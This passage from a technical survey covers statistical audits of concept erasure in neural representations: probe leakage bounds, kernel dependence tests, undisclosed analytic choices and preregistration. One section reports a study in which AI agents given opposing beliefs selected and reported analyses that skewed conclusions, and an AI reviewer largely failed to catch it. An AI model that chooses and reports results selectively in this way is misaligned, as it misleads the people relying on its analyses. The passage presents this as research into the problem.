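This approach needs many more examples than coordinates. Even if the true R² is zero, its estimate from n examples with d coordinates averages d/(n − 1). With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 examples, a linear predictor can fit any labels perfectly, so the estimate is 1. Equal means also do not guarantee chance accuracy or an AUROC of 0.5, as the earlier example with groups at −1, 0 and 3 showed.

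To bound accuracy directly, researchers can apply the intersection-union argument to the entire class of linear probes. Let b now be the best linear probe of all. Its score on n new examples falls short of its true accuracy by more than √(ln 20/(2n)) at most 5% of the time, by Hoeffding's inequality. The highest score that any linear probe can achieve on those examples is at least as high as b's. With at least 95% confidence, therefore,

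a_b ≤ (highest achievable score) + √(ln 20/(2n)).

To find the highest achievable score, researchers have to fit a linear probe as closely as they can to the test examples themselves. Overfitting only raises the upper bound on leakage, although fitting to the test examples would be a serious error when claiming that a concept is present.

With 1,000 examples and 4,096 coordinates, the highest achievable score is 100%, so the bound is useless. If the coordinates are independent and normal and carry no signal, even the mean-difference probe scores about Φ(√(d/n)) on its own training data. That score falls to 55% only when n is about 63 times d, or roughly 260,000 examples for 4,096 coordinates. The exact highest score is also hard to find in many dimensions, so a fitted probe gives only an approximation.

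### Equal means on the fitting data

Both methods require examples that the eraser has not seen. LEACE makes the group means equal on its fitting data by construction, so an equality test on those data always succeeds. The intersection-union argument also fails on those data, because it requires the best probe to be fixed before the test examples are drawn, and the best probe depends on the erased representation, which depends on the fitting data.

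He and colleagues compared how probes performed on fitting data and on new data, using 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces and four vision models. On the fitting data, linear probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time. On photographs of other people, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model, and small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

The remaining linear leakage comes from estimating the means on a finite sample. LEACE removes the estimated difference between the group means, which points in a slightly different direction from the true one. For a strong concept, He and colleagues show that the squared difference left between the means, with each coordinate rescaled, is proportional to d/n, where n is the number of fitting examples, and hardly depends on how strong the concept was before erasure.

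This explains the size of the leakage that Sharma and Khattar found on held-out images, where linear probes scored 58.5% to 59.8%. Their ResNet-18 features have 512 coordinates, and their main experiments used 4,000 images to fit the eraser and another 4,000 to train the attacker's probes, so r² in the earlier formula is about 512/4,000 = 0.128. A linear probe using the exact remaining direction would have 64% accuracy, and one trained on 4,000 images would have about 60%, close to the observed scores.

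By the same calculation, the eraser would need about 32,000 fitting examples to bring the best linear probe down to 55% on new data. With 4,096 coordinates it would need about 260,000. These figures assume normally distributed features, so they are only a guide.

### Kernel tests of dependence

Kernel tests extend the comparison of means to nonlinear patterns. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two vectors are and equals the dot product of two longer lists of features, φ(x) and φ(x′). The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence between the representation and the label. For a two-valued concept, it is proportional to the squared distance between the groups' average features:

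D² = (average similarity within group A) + (average similarity within group B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

If k is the ordinary dot product, D is the distance between the group means. A Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2h²)), has infinitely many features, so the averages also reflect differences in spread and shape. Simai and colleagues note that, with such kernels, HSIC on unlimited data is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent.

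An upper bound on D limits many probes at once. If a probe's score is w·φ(x), its average scores in the two groups differ by at most ‖w‖D. But a probe with a sharp, irregular boundary needs a very large ‖w‖, so even a small D barely limits how much its average scores can differ.

The result also depends on the bandwidth h. If h is too small, every vector resembles only itself and the test has little power. If h is very large, the test detects little beyond a difference in means. Trying several bandwidths is another search, so researchers should correct for it when they test for dependence.

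Power also depends heavily on sample size. In the tests by Simai and colleagues described earlier, dependence was detected in half of the larger samples but in none of the 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. If the samples were independent, zero detections in 20 suggest that the test's power at that size was below about 14%. The eraser was also trained to minimise an estimate of HSIC, so a low value on the training data would partly be a result of that training. Simai and colleagues therefore tested held-out data, and they note that training on a finite sample does not guarantee complete independence.

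Even when an erased representation is completely independent of a concept, someone with other information may still be able to recover the concept from it. He and colleagues give an example with two independent coin flips, W and Z, where Z is the concept. The erased representation is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. It is independent of Z, but anyone who also knows W can work out Z exactly.

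He and colleagues found a weaker version of this problem in chest X-rays, after using LEACE to erase whether the patient had a chest tube. Chest tubes are a common treatment for a collapsed lung, so that diagnosis alone predicts them with an AUROC of 0.886. The erased representations still added information beyond the diagnosis, even though a probe on them reached only 0.804. When the researchers gave the probe the diagnosis and compared only patients who shared it, the AUROC was 0.771. Anyone claiming that a concept is absent should therefore state what else they assume the reader of the representation knows.

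### Why no finite sample can bound every classifier

No test set can give a useful upper bound on the accuracy of every possible classifier without further assumptions. Suppose a representation takes one of a billion equally likely values, and a study has 1,000 test examples. The probability that any value appears twice is only about 0.05%. Now consider two ways in which the labels could arise:

- **Fresh coin flips.** Each example's label is a new coin flip, so no classifier can be more than 50% accurate on new data.
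- **A stored table.** One coin flip for each of the billion values fixes its label permanently, so a classifier that has the table is 100% accurate.

Unless a value repeats, the 1,000 test labels look like independent coin flips in both cases, so no statistical method can tell the two cases apart. A valid 95% upper bound must equal 100% at least 95% of the time when the labels come from a stored table. It must therefore also equal 100% almost 95% of the time when the labels are fresh coin flips, even though the representation then contains no information about them.

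Restricting the class of probes avoids this problem, because a linear probe with a few thousand weights cannot store a billion arbitrary labels. Assuming that similar vectors have similar label probabilities also avoids it, because examples then carry information about their neighbours. The bound is guaranteed only if the assumption holds, and a classifier outside the stated class may still recover the concept.

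## Undisclosed choices in an erasure audit

An upper bound on leakage applies to a stated set of probes and a stated scoring method. Auditors choose both, often after a first look at the data, and rarely report what else they might have chosen.

### One reported test, many possible tests

Gelman and Loken (2013) called this problem the garden of forking paths. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) summarise the argument that a p-value can be invalid even when researchers ran only one test, if they chose that test after seeing the data. An error rate describes how a procedure performs over repeated samples, so the choice of test is part of the procedure if a different sample would have led to a different test.

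Suppose an auditor plans a single equivalence test with a five-point margin. A plot of the test examples shows that the two groups overlap more at layer 20 than at layer 12, so the auditor tests layer 20. With a slightly different sample, the groups would have overlapped more at layer 12, and the auditor would have tested that layer instead. If both layers truly leak five points, with independent errors, and the auditor can reliably tell from the plot which will score lower, the test wrongly passes 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time instead of 5%. If the plot covers all 32 layers, under the same assumptions, the rate rises to 81%.

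Reporting only the layer that looks cleanest raises the error rate above 5%, even though the auditor in this example has not cheated or run a second test. Reporting the largest upper bound over all 32 layers would have kept the error rate at 5%.

### Which way each choice pushes the verdict

The table lists eight forks in an erasure audit.

| Fork | Lowers measured leakage | Raises measured leakage |
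|---|---|---|
| Layer | Reading one layer that looks clean | Taking the highest score over all layers |
| Probe budget | Few probe types, little training data | Many probe types, ample training data |
| Restarts | One random start, or the average of several | The maximum over several |
| Metric | Accuracy when one label is common | AUROC or cross-entropy |
| Baseline | A demanding one, such as the accuracy of guessing from the task label | A lenient one, such as 50% when one label is more common |
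| Split | Scoring a linear probe on the eraser's fitting data | Putting the same people in the probe's training and test sets |
| Eraser seed | The best of several | The worst of several |
| Stopping point | Ending the search once a few probes fail | Adding probes until one succeeds |

Some choices in the right-hand column reveal real leakage, while others create a false impression of it. A nonlinear probe with enough training data may find a signal that a linear one misses, whereas a lenient baseline increases the reported leakage without changing the probe's accuracy. In the sentiment tweets discussed earlier, a probe predicted dialect with 64.1% accuracy, which is one point of leakage against the majority baseline and 14 points against a 50% baseline.

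An auditor who hopes to show that a concept has been erased gains by trying too few probes. Readers can mistake the short search for restraint, because they have learned to distrust long searches, which help researchers who hope to find a concept. Suppose only one of the 640 probes in the running example can read the concept. An auditor who runs 32 of them at random has a 95% chance of missing it. The same auditor gains by trying many erasers, because testing them against a few weak probes makes it easy to find one that seems to work.

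Auditors must also decide what to assume an attacker knows. Simai and colleagues tested the effect of this assumption on methods that steer a language model's activations away from toxicity. After one method, MiMiC, newly trained probes recovered the original toxicity label with 71.3% accuracy. But MiMiC applies an invertible linear map and a shift, so anyone who knows the map can undo it. When the researchers undid it before training the probes, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% on untouched activations.

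### Three probe restarts and five eraser seeds

Simai and colleagues disclose how they handled restarts and eraser seeds. They say that their rule follows the protocol of an earlier eraser, Obliviator, and they apply it to every method in their comparison:

1. Train each eraser configuration from 5 random seeds.
2. For each seed, train the leakage probe from 3 random starts and record the highest accuracy as the leakage.
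3. Measure utility, such as accuracy on profession, with a single probe.
4. Report the seed with the highest total of utility minus leakage, summed over the points on the method's trade-off curve.

Taking the maximum over restarts raises measured leakage, while choosing the best seed lowers it. Suppose erasure is perfect for every seed, all seeds have the same utility, the curve has one point and the test set has 1,000 examples. If the errors of all 15 probes are independent, the highest of each seed's three scores averages 51.3%. The lowest of these maxima across the five seeds averages 50.0%, so the two effects happen to cancel here.

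The upward bias from taking the highest restart and the downward bias from taking the lowest seed do not cancel if the restarts make similar predictions, which is likely because they use the same vectors. If the correlation is 0.8 between restarts and zero between seeds, the highest of three restarts averages only 50.6%, and the lowest of the five maxima averages 48.8%. An eraser that truly allowed 52% accuracy would be reported at about 50.8%. If utility scores are as noisy as leakage scores, the selection acts partly on utility, so reported leakage is about 0.6 points too low on average and reported utility about 1.2 points too high.

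An auditor can take the largest upper bound over probe restarts without fresh data, because that bound is valid however many probes the auditor tries. This assumes that the test scores do not affect which probe is strongest. Choosing an eraser's seed by its test scores breaks the assumption, because it favours erasers whose strongest probe scored low by chance. Suppose five independent erasers each leak exactly as much as the margin, and each has one probe much stronger than the rest. Each eraser has a 5% chance of wrongly passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 23%.

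Researchers can avoid this by choosing the seed on validation data, then scoring probes for that eraser on examples not used to choose the seed. If they have no fresh data, they can test each of the five erasers at the 1% level.

Seed selection probably does not explain the main result of Simai and colleagues. At the same gender accuracy and under the same selection rule, their eraser kept profession accuracy about 13 points higher than one version of Obliviator and about 18 points higher than another. A selection bias of a point or two matters more for the claim that gender accuracy is close to its majority baseline.

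Even with fresh data, the best result from five seeds does not show what to expect from training an eraser once. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, instead average over ten seeds, and compare only results with less than 10% leakage on an adjusted scale, as measured by a linear probe. They combined their own preprocessing with several erasers and measured accuracy on the worst-performing group in a set of bird photographs. Accuracy was 55.6% ± 11.3 with an eraser called KRaM and 74.7% ± 1.0 with one called RLACE. If these spreads are standard deviations and the results are roughly normal, reporting the best of five seeds would add about 13 points to the first figure but only about one to the second.

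In a privacy audit, an average over seeds can hide one that leaks badly. The custodian releases only one eraser, so they need a bound for that eraser.

### Whole populations and people with the same task label

Auditors also choose which examples to compare. They can test whether a probe detects the concept either across the whole population or within a group of examples that share a task label. He and colleagues showed that these two tests can give different results in the chest X-ray data introduced earlier, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the concept is the presence of a chest tube.

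They also proved that a useful linear representation cannot pass both audits when the task and concept are associated. Let W be the task label and Z the concept, both 0 or 1, and define

β = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0).

Take a linear score s whose average depends on the task label but not on the concept once the task label is known. Call its averages g₁ for W = 1 and g₀ for W = 0. Averaging over the mix of task labels in each concept group gives

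E[s | Z = 1] − E[s | Z = 0] = β(g₁ − g₀).

Linear guardedness over the whole population requires the left-hand side to be zero. If β is not zero, g₁ must then equal g₀, so the score no longer separates the task labels on average. If an eraser achieves linear guardedness and keeps a linear task signal, it must therefore leave some linear information about the concept within at least one task group.

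In the X-rays, about 88% of patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, so the difference β is about 0.77. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 1/2 + |β|/2. After LEACE, the data pass two common population audits, because a linear probe is at chance on the eraser's fitting data and the strongest held-out attack predicts the tube less well than the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the 95% interval for the AUROC is 0.744 to 0.797, well above chance.

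The choice of audit also changes which eraser looks better. He and colleagues built a version of LEACE that removes the concept's mean difference separately within each task group. Over the whole population, the attack reached 0.857 with this version and 0.804 with ordinary LEACE, so the new version appears to leak more. Within diagnoses, the scores were not clearly different, at 0.767 and 0.771. The new version also damaged the task much less, lowering a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lungs by 0.042, compared with 0.176 for ordinary LEACE.

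He and colleagues tested how general these effects are on their celebrity photographs, a set of 202,599 images of 10,177 people, labelled with 40 attributes such as smiling or wearing lipstick. They used 20% of the people for exploration and held out the rest for the main experiment. Before looking at the held-out data, they fixed 100 pairs of attributes, with one as the task and the other as the concept. They kept the 85 pairs for which every test fold had at least 100 images of each combination of labels. The values of |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684.

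Five-fold cross-validation kept all photographs of a person in the same fold, and the eraser and the attacks were fitted on different people. Among photographs with the same task label, the average AUROC after LEACE was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the vision model. Its excess over 0.5 was still 91.5% to 97.3% of what it had been before LEACE.

On these photographs, however, the choice between a population audit and a within-task audit made little difference. The population score exceeded the within-task score by only about 0.003 on average, and the nonlinear population attacks still detected the leakage. Only the linear probe on the fitting data missed it. The difference between the scores grew with the strength of the association between task and concept, but removing one pair, smiling and high cheekbones, roughly halved the slope. The evidence that this choice can reverse an audit's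 conclusion therefore comes from one pair of labels in one hospital's X-rays. Auditors have most reason to check the effect of this choice when the task and concept are strongly associated.

### Analysts with opposing beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether an analyst's beliefs can determine which analysis they choose in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave AI agents four datasets and a question about each, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Half of the agents received a short statement of belief on one side of the question, and the other half received the opposing view. All had the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to seek a particular result.

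Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, seeing all its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 to report. Twenty agents for each belief and question produced 160 reports. On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reached systematically different conclusions. On immigration, the average gap between their estimates was 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views that had analysed the same data. A gap of 0.008 remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, so the agents' choices could produce disagreement even without a real effect in the data.

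The logs show that the two sides had almost the same average results in the first round. The gap widened as the agents tried different models, and widened again when they chose which model to report. One agent that opposed immigration took a simple model's negative estimate as evidence, while one that favoured immigration attributed a nearly identical estimate to differences between countries and added controls. An erasure auditor could similarly dismiss a high probe score as memorisation and switch to a simpler probe.

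Review of the final reports did not catch this. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the results above include only those that passed. A majority of three human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. These pass rates are rough, since the human reviewers often disagreed and the AI reviewer matched their majority verdict on only 28 of the 40. Even a perfect reviewer would have had trouble catching it, because reviewers saw a summary of the chosen model and not the other 99. Someone reviewing an erasure audit is in the same position if the paper describes only the final probe.

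### Does the m-value work for probe suites?

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value (short for "multiverse value") to show how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that researchers could reasonably have run. Let A be an analysis drawn from a distribution Π of acceptable analyses, and T(A) its result on the observed data. For a reported result t₀,

m = 2 · min{P(T(A) ≤ t₀), P(T(A) ≥ t₀)}.

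An m-value is like a p-value, except that the analysis varies while the data stay fixed. If the reported analysis is a random draw from Π and the results are continuous, m is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A small m therefore suggests that someone chose a result from the edge of the range that the analyses in Π produce.

Miao and colleagues estimated Π for the immigration question from 4,392 models that AI agents had fitted and that passed review. The agents had been given opposing beliefs or none. Of 897 results reported by human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for human teams and 16.7% for the agents. This is consistent with selective reporting, but human teams may also have used sound methods that the agents rarely tried.

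The m-value does not apply directly to individual probes. If Π consists of the 640 probes in the running example, the highest score has an m-value of 2/640, or about 0.003, whether or not the representation contains the concept. An auditor claiming that the concept is absent should report the highest score, but a test based on the m-value would flag that honest report and pass one that used a mediocre probe.

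It is more useful to treat each draw from Π as a whole audit, with its own layers, probe suite, metric and split, and T as that audit's upper bound on leakage. Only the lower tail matters, because the concern is that the reported audit found unusually little leakage. If 2 of 100 reasonable audits give a bound as low as the reported one, the one-sided m-value is 0.02.

Even then, the m-value depends heavily on which audits count as reasonable. Adding 100 audits with undertrained probes, all with lower bounds than the reported one, would raise it from 0.02 to 102/200 = 0.51 and make the reported audit look typical. An absence claim is also false if even one audit in 100 finds a probe that works on fresh data, whatever the other 99 find. The m-value can therefore help to detect selective reporting, but a typical result is not evidence of erasure.

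### Preregistration

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for experiments that treat language models as participants. Researchers using it must report exact model versions, settings and prompts, and describe their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried. They must also state which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory.

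Vaccaro tested in 2,430 ways whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Each additional run takes seconds and costs very little, so a researcher could try many versions without reporting them in the paper.

For an erasure audit, a plan could settle all eight forks in the table, as well as the equivalence margin. It should set a minimum amount of searching, not a maximum. If auditors add probes after seeing the results, the largest upper bound can only rise, so it remains valid for the probes in the plan. But dropping a probe can lower the bound, so it may no longer be valid for those probes.

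Preregistration makes a weak search visible but does not strengthen it. An auditor can register five undertrained linear probes and follow the plan perfectly. Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, which suggests that preregistration restrains researchers who want to find an effect. An auditor who hopes for erasure wants a null result, so that evidence is little help in judging whether preregistration would restrain them.

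A careful plan can also fail unexpectedly. He and colleagues had planned to choose between a linear and a neural-network attack by their within-diagnosis scores on validation data. But the X-ray validation sets contained only one to nine images of a chest tube without a collapsed lung, so they used the plan's fallback and chose by whole-population scores. For two of their three image models, the attacks chosen this way had within-diagnosis AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.648, while the neural network alone reached 0.723 and 0.731. They reported both sets of figures, so readers can use the stronger attack. They also disclosed that they had explored the X-ray data, but not the sealed photographs, before writing the plan.

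### Logging every probe and reporting many audits

A complete log records every probe and eraser that the researchers trained, with its settings, scores and the reason for trying it. A reader can then count the candidates, rerun the selection and check whether the search stopped when the scores looked good. Code often contains choices that the written account omits. Balaji and colleagues call these silent decisions. Their system uses a language model to extract decisions from the code and reports of many analyses, then groups them into forks and links each one to the lines that implement it.

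A list of forks written in advance can miss important ones. Balaji and colleagues cite a study of AI analysts in which about a third of 1,120 recovered decisions fell outside the fixed list of categories. A log can show which probes the auditors ran, but not a stronger probe they never thought of. This limitation matters particularly for claims that a concept is absent.

A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. Eight choices with two options each give 256 audits, and 640 probes per audit bring the total to 163,840 scores, although many audits could share the same trained probes. Readers could then see, for example, whether an eraser passes only when the auditors use accuracy instead of AUROC.

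It is hard to decide which combinations of choices are reasonable. Balaji and colleagues cite the criticism that a multiverse full of poorly justified alternatives can become an analytic "black hole". For erasure, including many weak audits would add low scores and reduce the average leakage. Finding nothing in 95% of audits would then be little evidence that the concept was erased. Researchers should report the largest leakage found and the choices that produced it, then check that result on fresh data.

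### An independent probe search

An auditor who hopes for erasure has little reason to keep searching, so a second team with the opposite incentive can help. The developers could give this team the erased vectors with labels for some examples and hold back other labelled examples. The team would search as widely as it likes, then submit one probe to be scored on the held-back examples. If that probe does significantly better than chance, the developers cannot dismiss the result as the luckiest of thousands of attempts. Elazar and Goldberg's experiment was similar in that a new classifier found information that the adversary had missed during training.

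AI agents could make such searches cheaper. In the study by Miao and colleagues, each agent's 100 models cost about $1.68 and took about 15 minutes, although training probes on large representations would cost more. A developer could tell one group of agents that the eraser works and another that it leaks, then compare the strongest probes each group finds. Miao and colleagues did not study erasure, but their results suggest that the two groups would explore different options.

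If the second team finds no leakage, that result covers only the probes it tried. Two teams using the same standard software may also miss the same signal. Planting a signal of known strength, as described in the previous section, can show whether either team would have found leakage as large as the margin.

### A worked case with diffusion models

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used separate data for each stage of an erasure audit, but their disclosures show how choices made in one stage can still affect another. They studied text-to-image diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise, after developers had edited them to stop drawing a concept such as cats. They added a fixed direction to the edited model's activations and checked whether the concept returned.

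They found these directions with sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each concept, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the target, such as a cat and a dog in the same street. The prompts covered five kinds of scene, which they divided as follows:

- **Discovery, three kinds of scene:** choose three places in the network, train the autoencoders on the original model, and select 30 features that respond to the concept in the original model but respond less after erasure.
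- **Validation, one kind of scene:** choose how strongly to add the resulting direction, from seven options.
- **Test, one kind of scene:** compare the result with that of a direction built from random features.

An image was eligible for the comparison only if the original model drew the concept when asked and left it out under the matching prompt, and the edited model suppressed it. Of 78 combinations of 6 erasers and 13 concepts, 67 had enough eligible images. About a fifth of all candidate images were ineligible because the edited model still drew the concept. These are the clearest failures of erasure, and an audit that reported only the recovery rate among eligible images would leave them out. Shi and colleagues report them separately.

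They counted a concept as recovered if the chosen direction beat the random one in a paired test at the 5% level and had a success rate at least 20 percentage points higher across the images. They tried two rules for choosing places in the network, and recovered the concept in 22 of the 67 combinations with one rule and in 37 with the other. Counting every combination where at least one rule succeeded gives 40.

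Shi and colleagues disclose that test results influenced how they constructed the direction and judged whether the scene had survived. They ran the second rule on test scenes they had already inspected, and for one artistic style they used validation and test counts to set the eligibility thresholds. They therefore call all their results exploratory. These choices bias the audit towards finding leakage, the opposite of the bias one would expect from an eraser's developer.

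They then fixed the method and generated new images for cats and an eraser called UCE. The concept returned in 7 of 48 images with the chosen direction and in none with the random one. The 14.6-point difference is below their 20-point margin. The exploratory results had shown a 76% success rate for the same pair. The drop may be due to the new images and other changes in the set-up as well as the earlier selection.

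The new run missed the margin, but it still supports a small effect. All seven successes favoured the chosen direction, and the chance of that would be 1/2⁷, or about 0.8%, if neither direction were better. The run does not support the large effect in the exploratory results.

Even a large effect might not show that the edited model retained the concept. The direction comes from the original model, so it carries information about cats into the edited one. Shi and colleagues found that such a direction can produce the target even when the prompt does not mention it. Their audit measures how readily the edited model responds to information supplied from outside. A probe trained on the edited model's own activations would test what information remains there.
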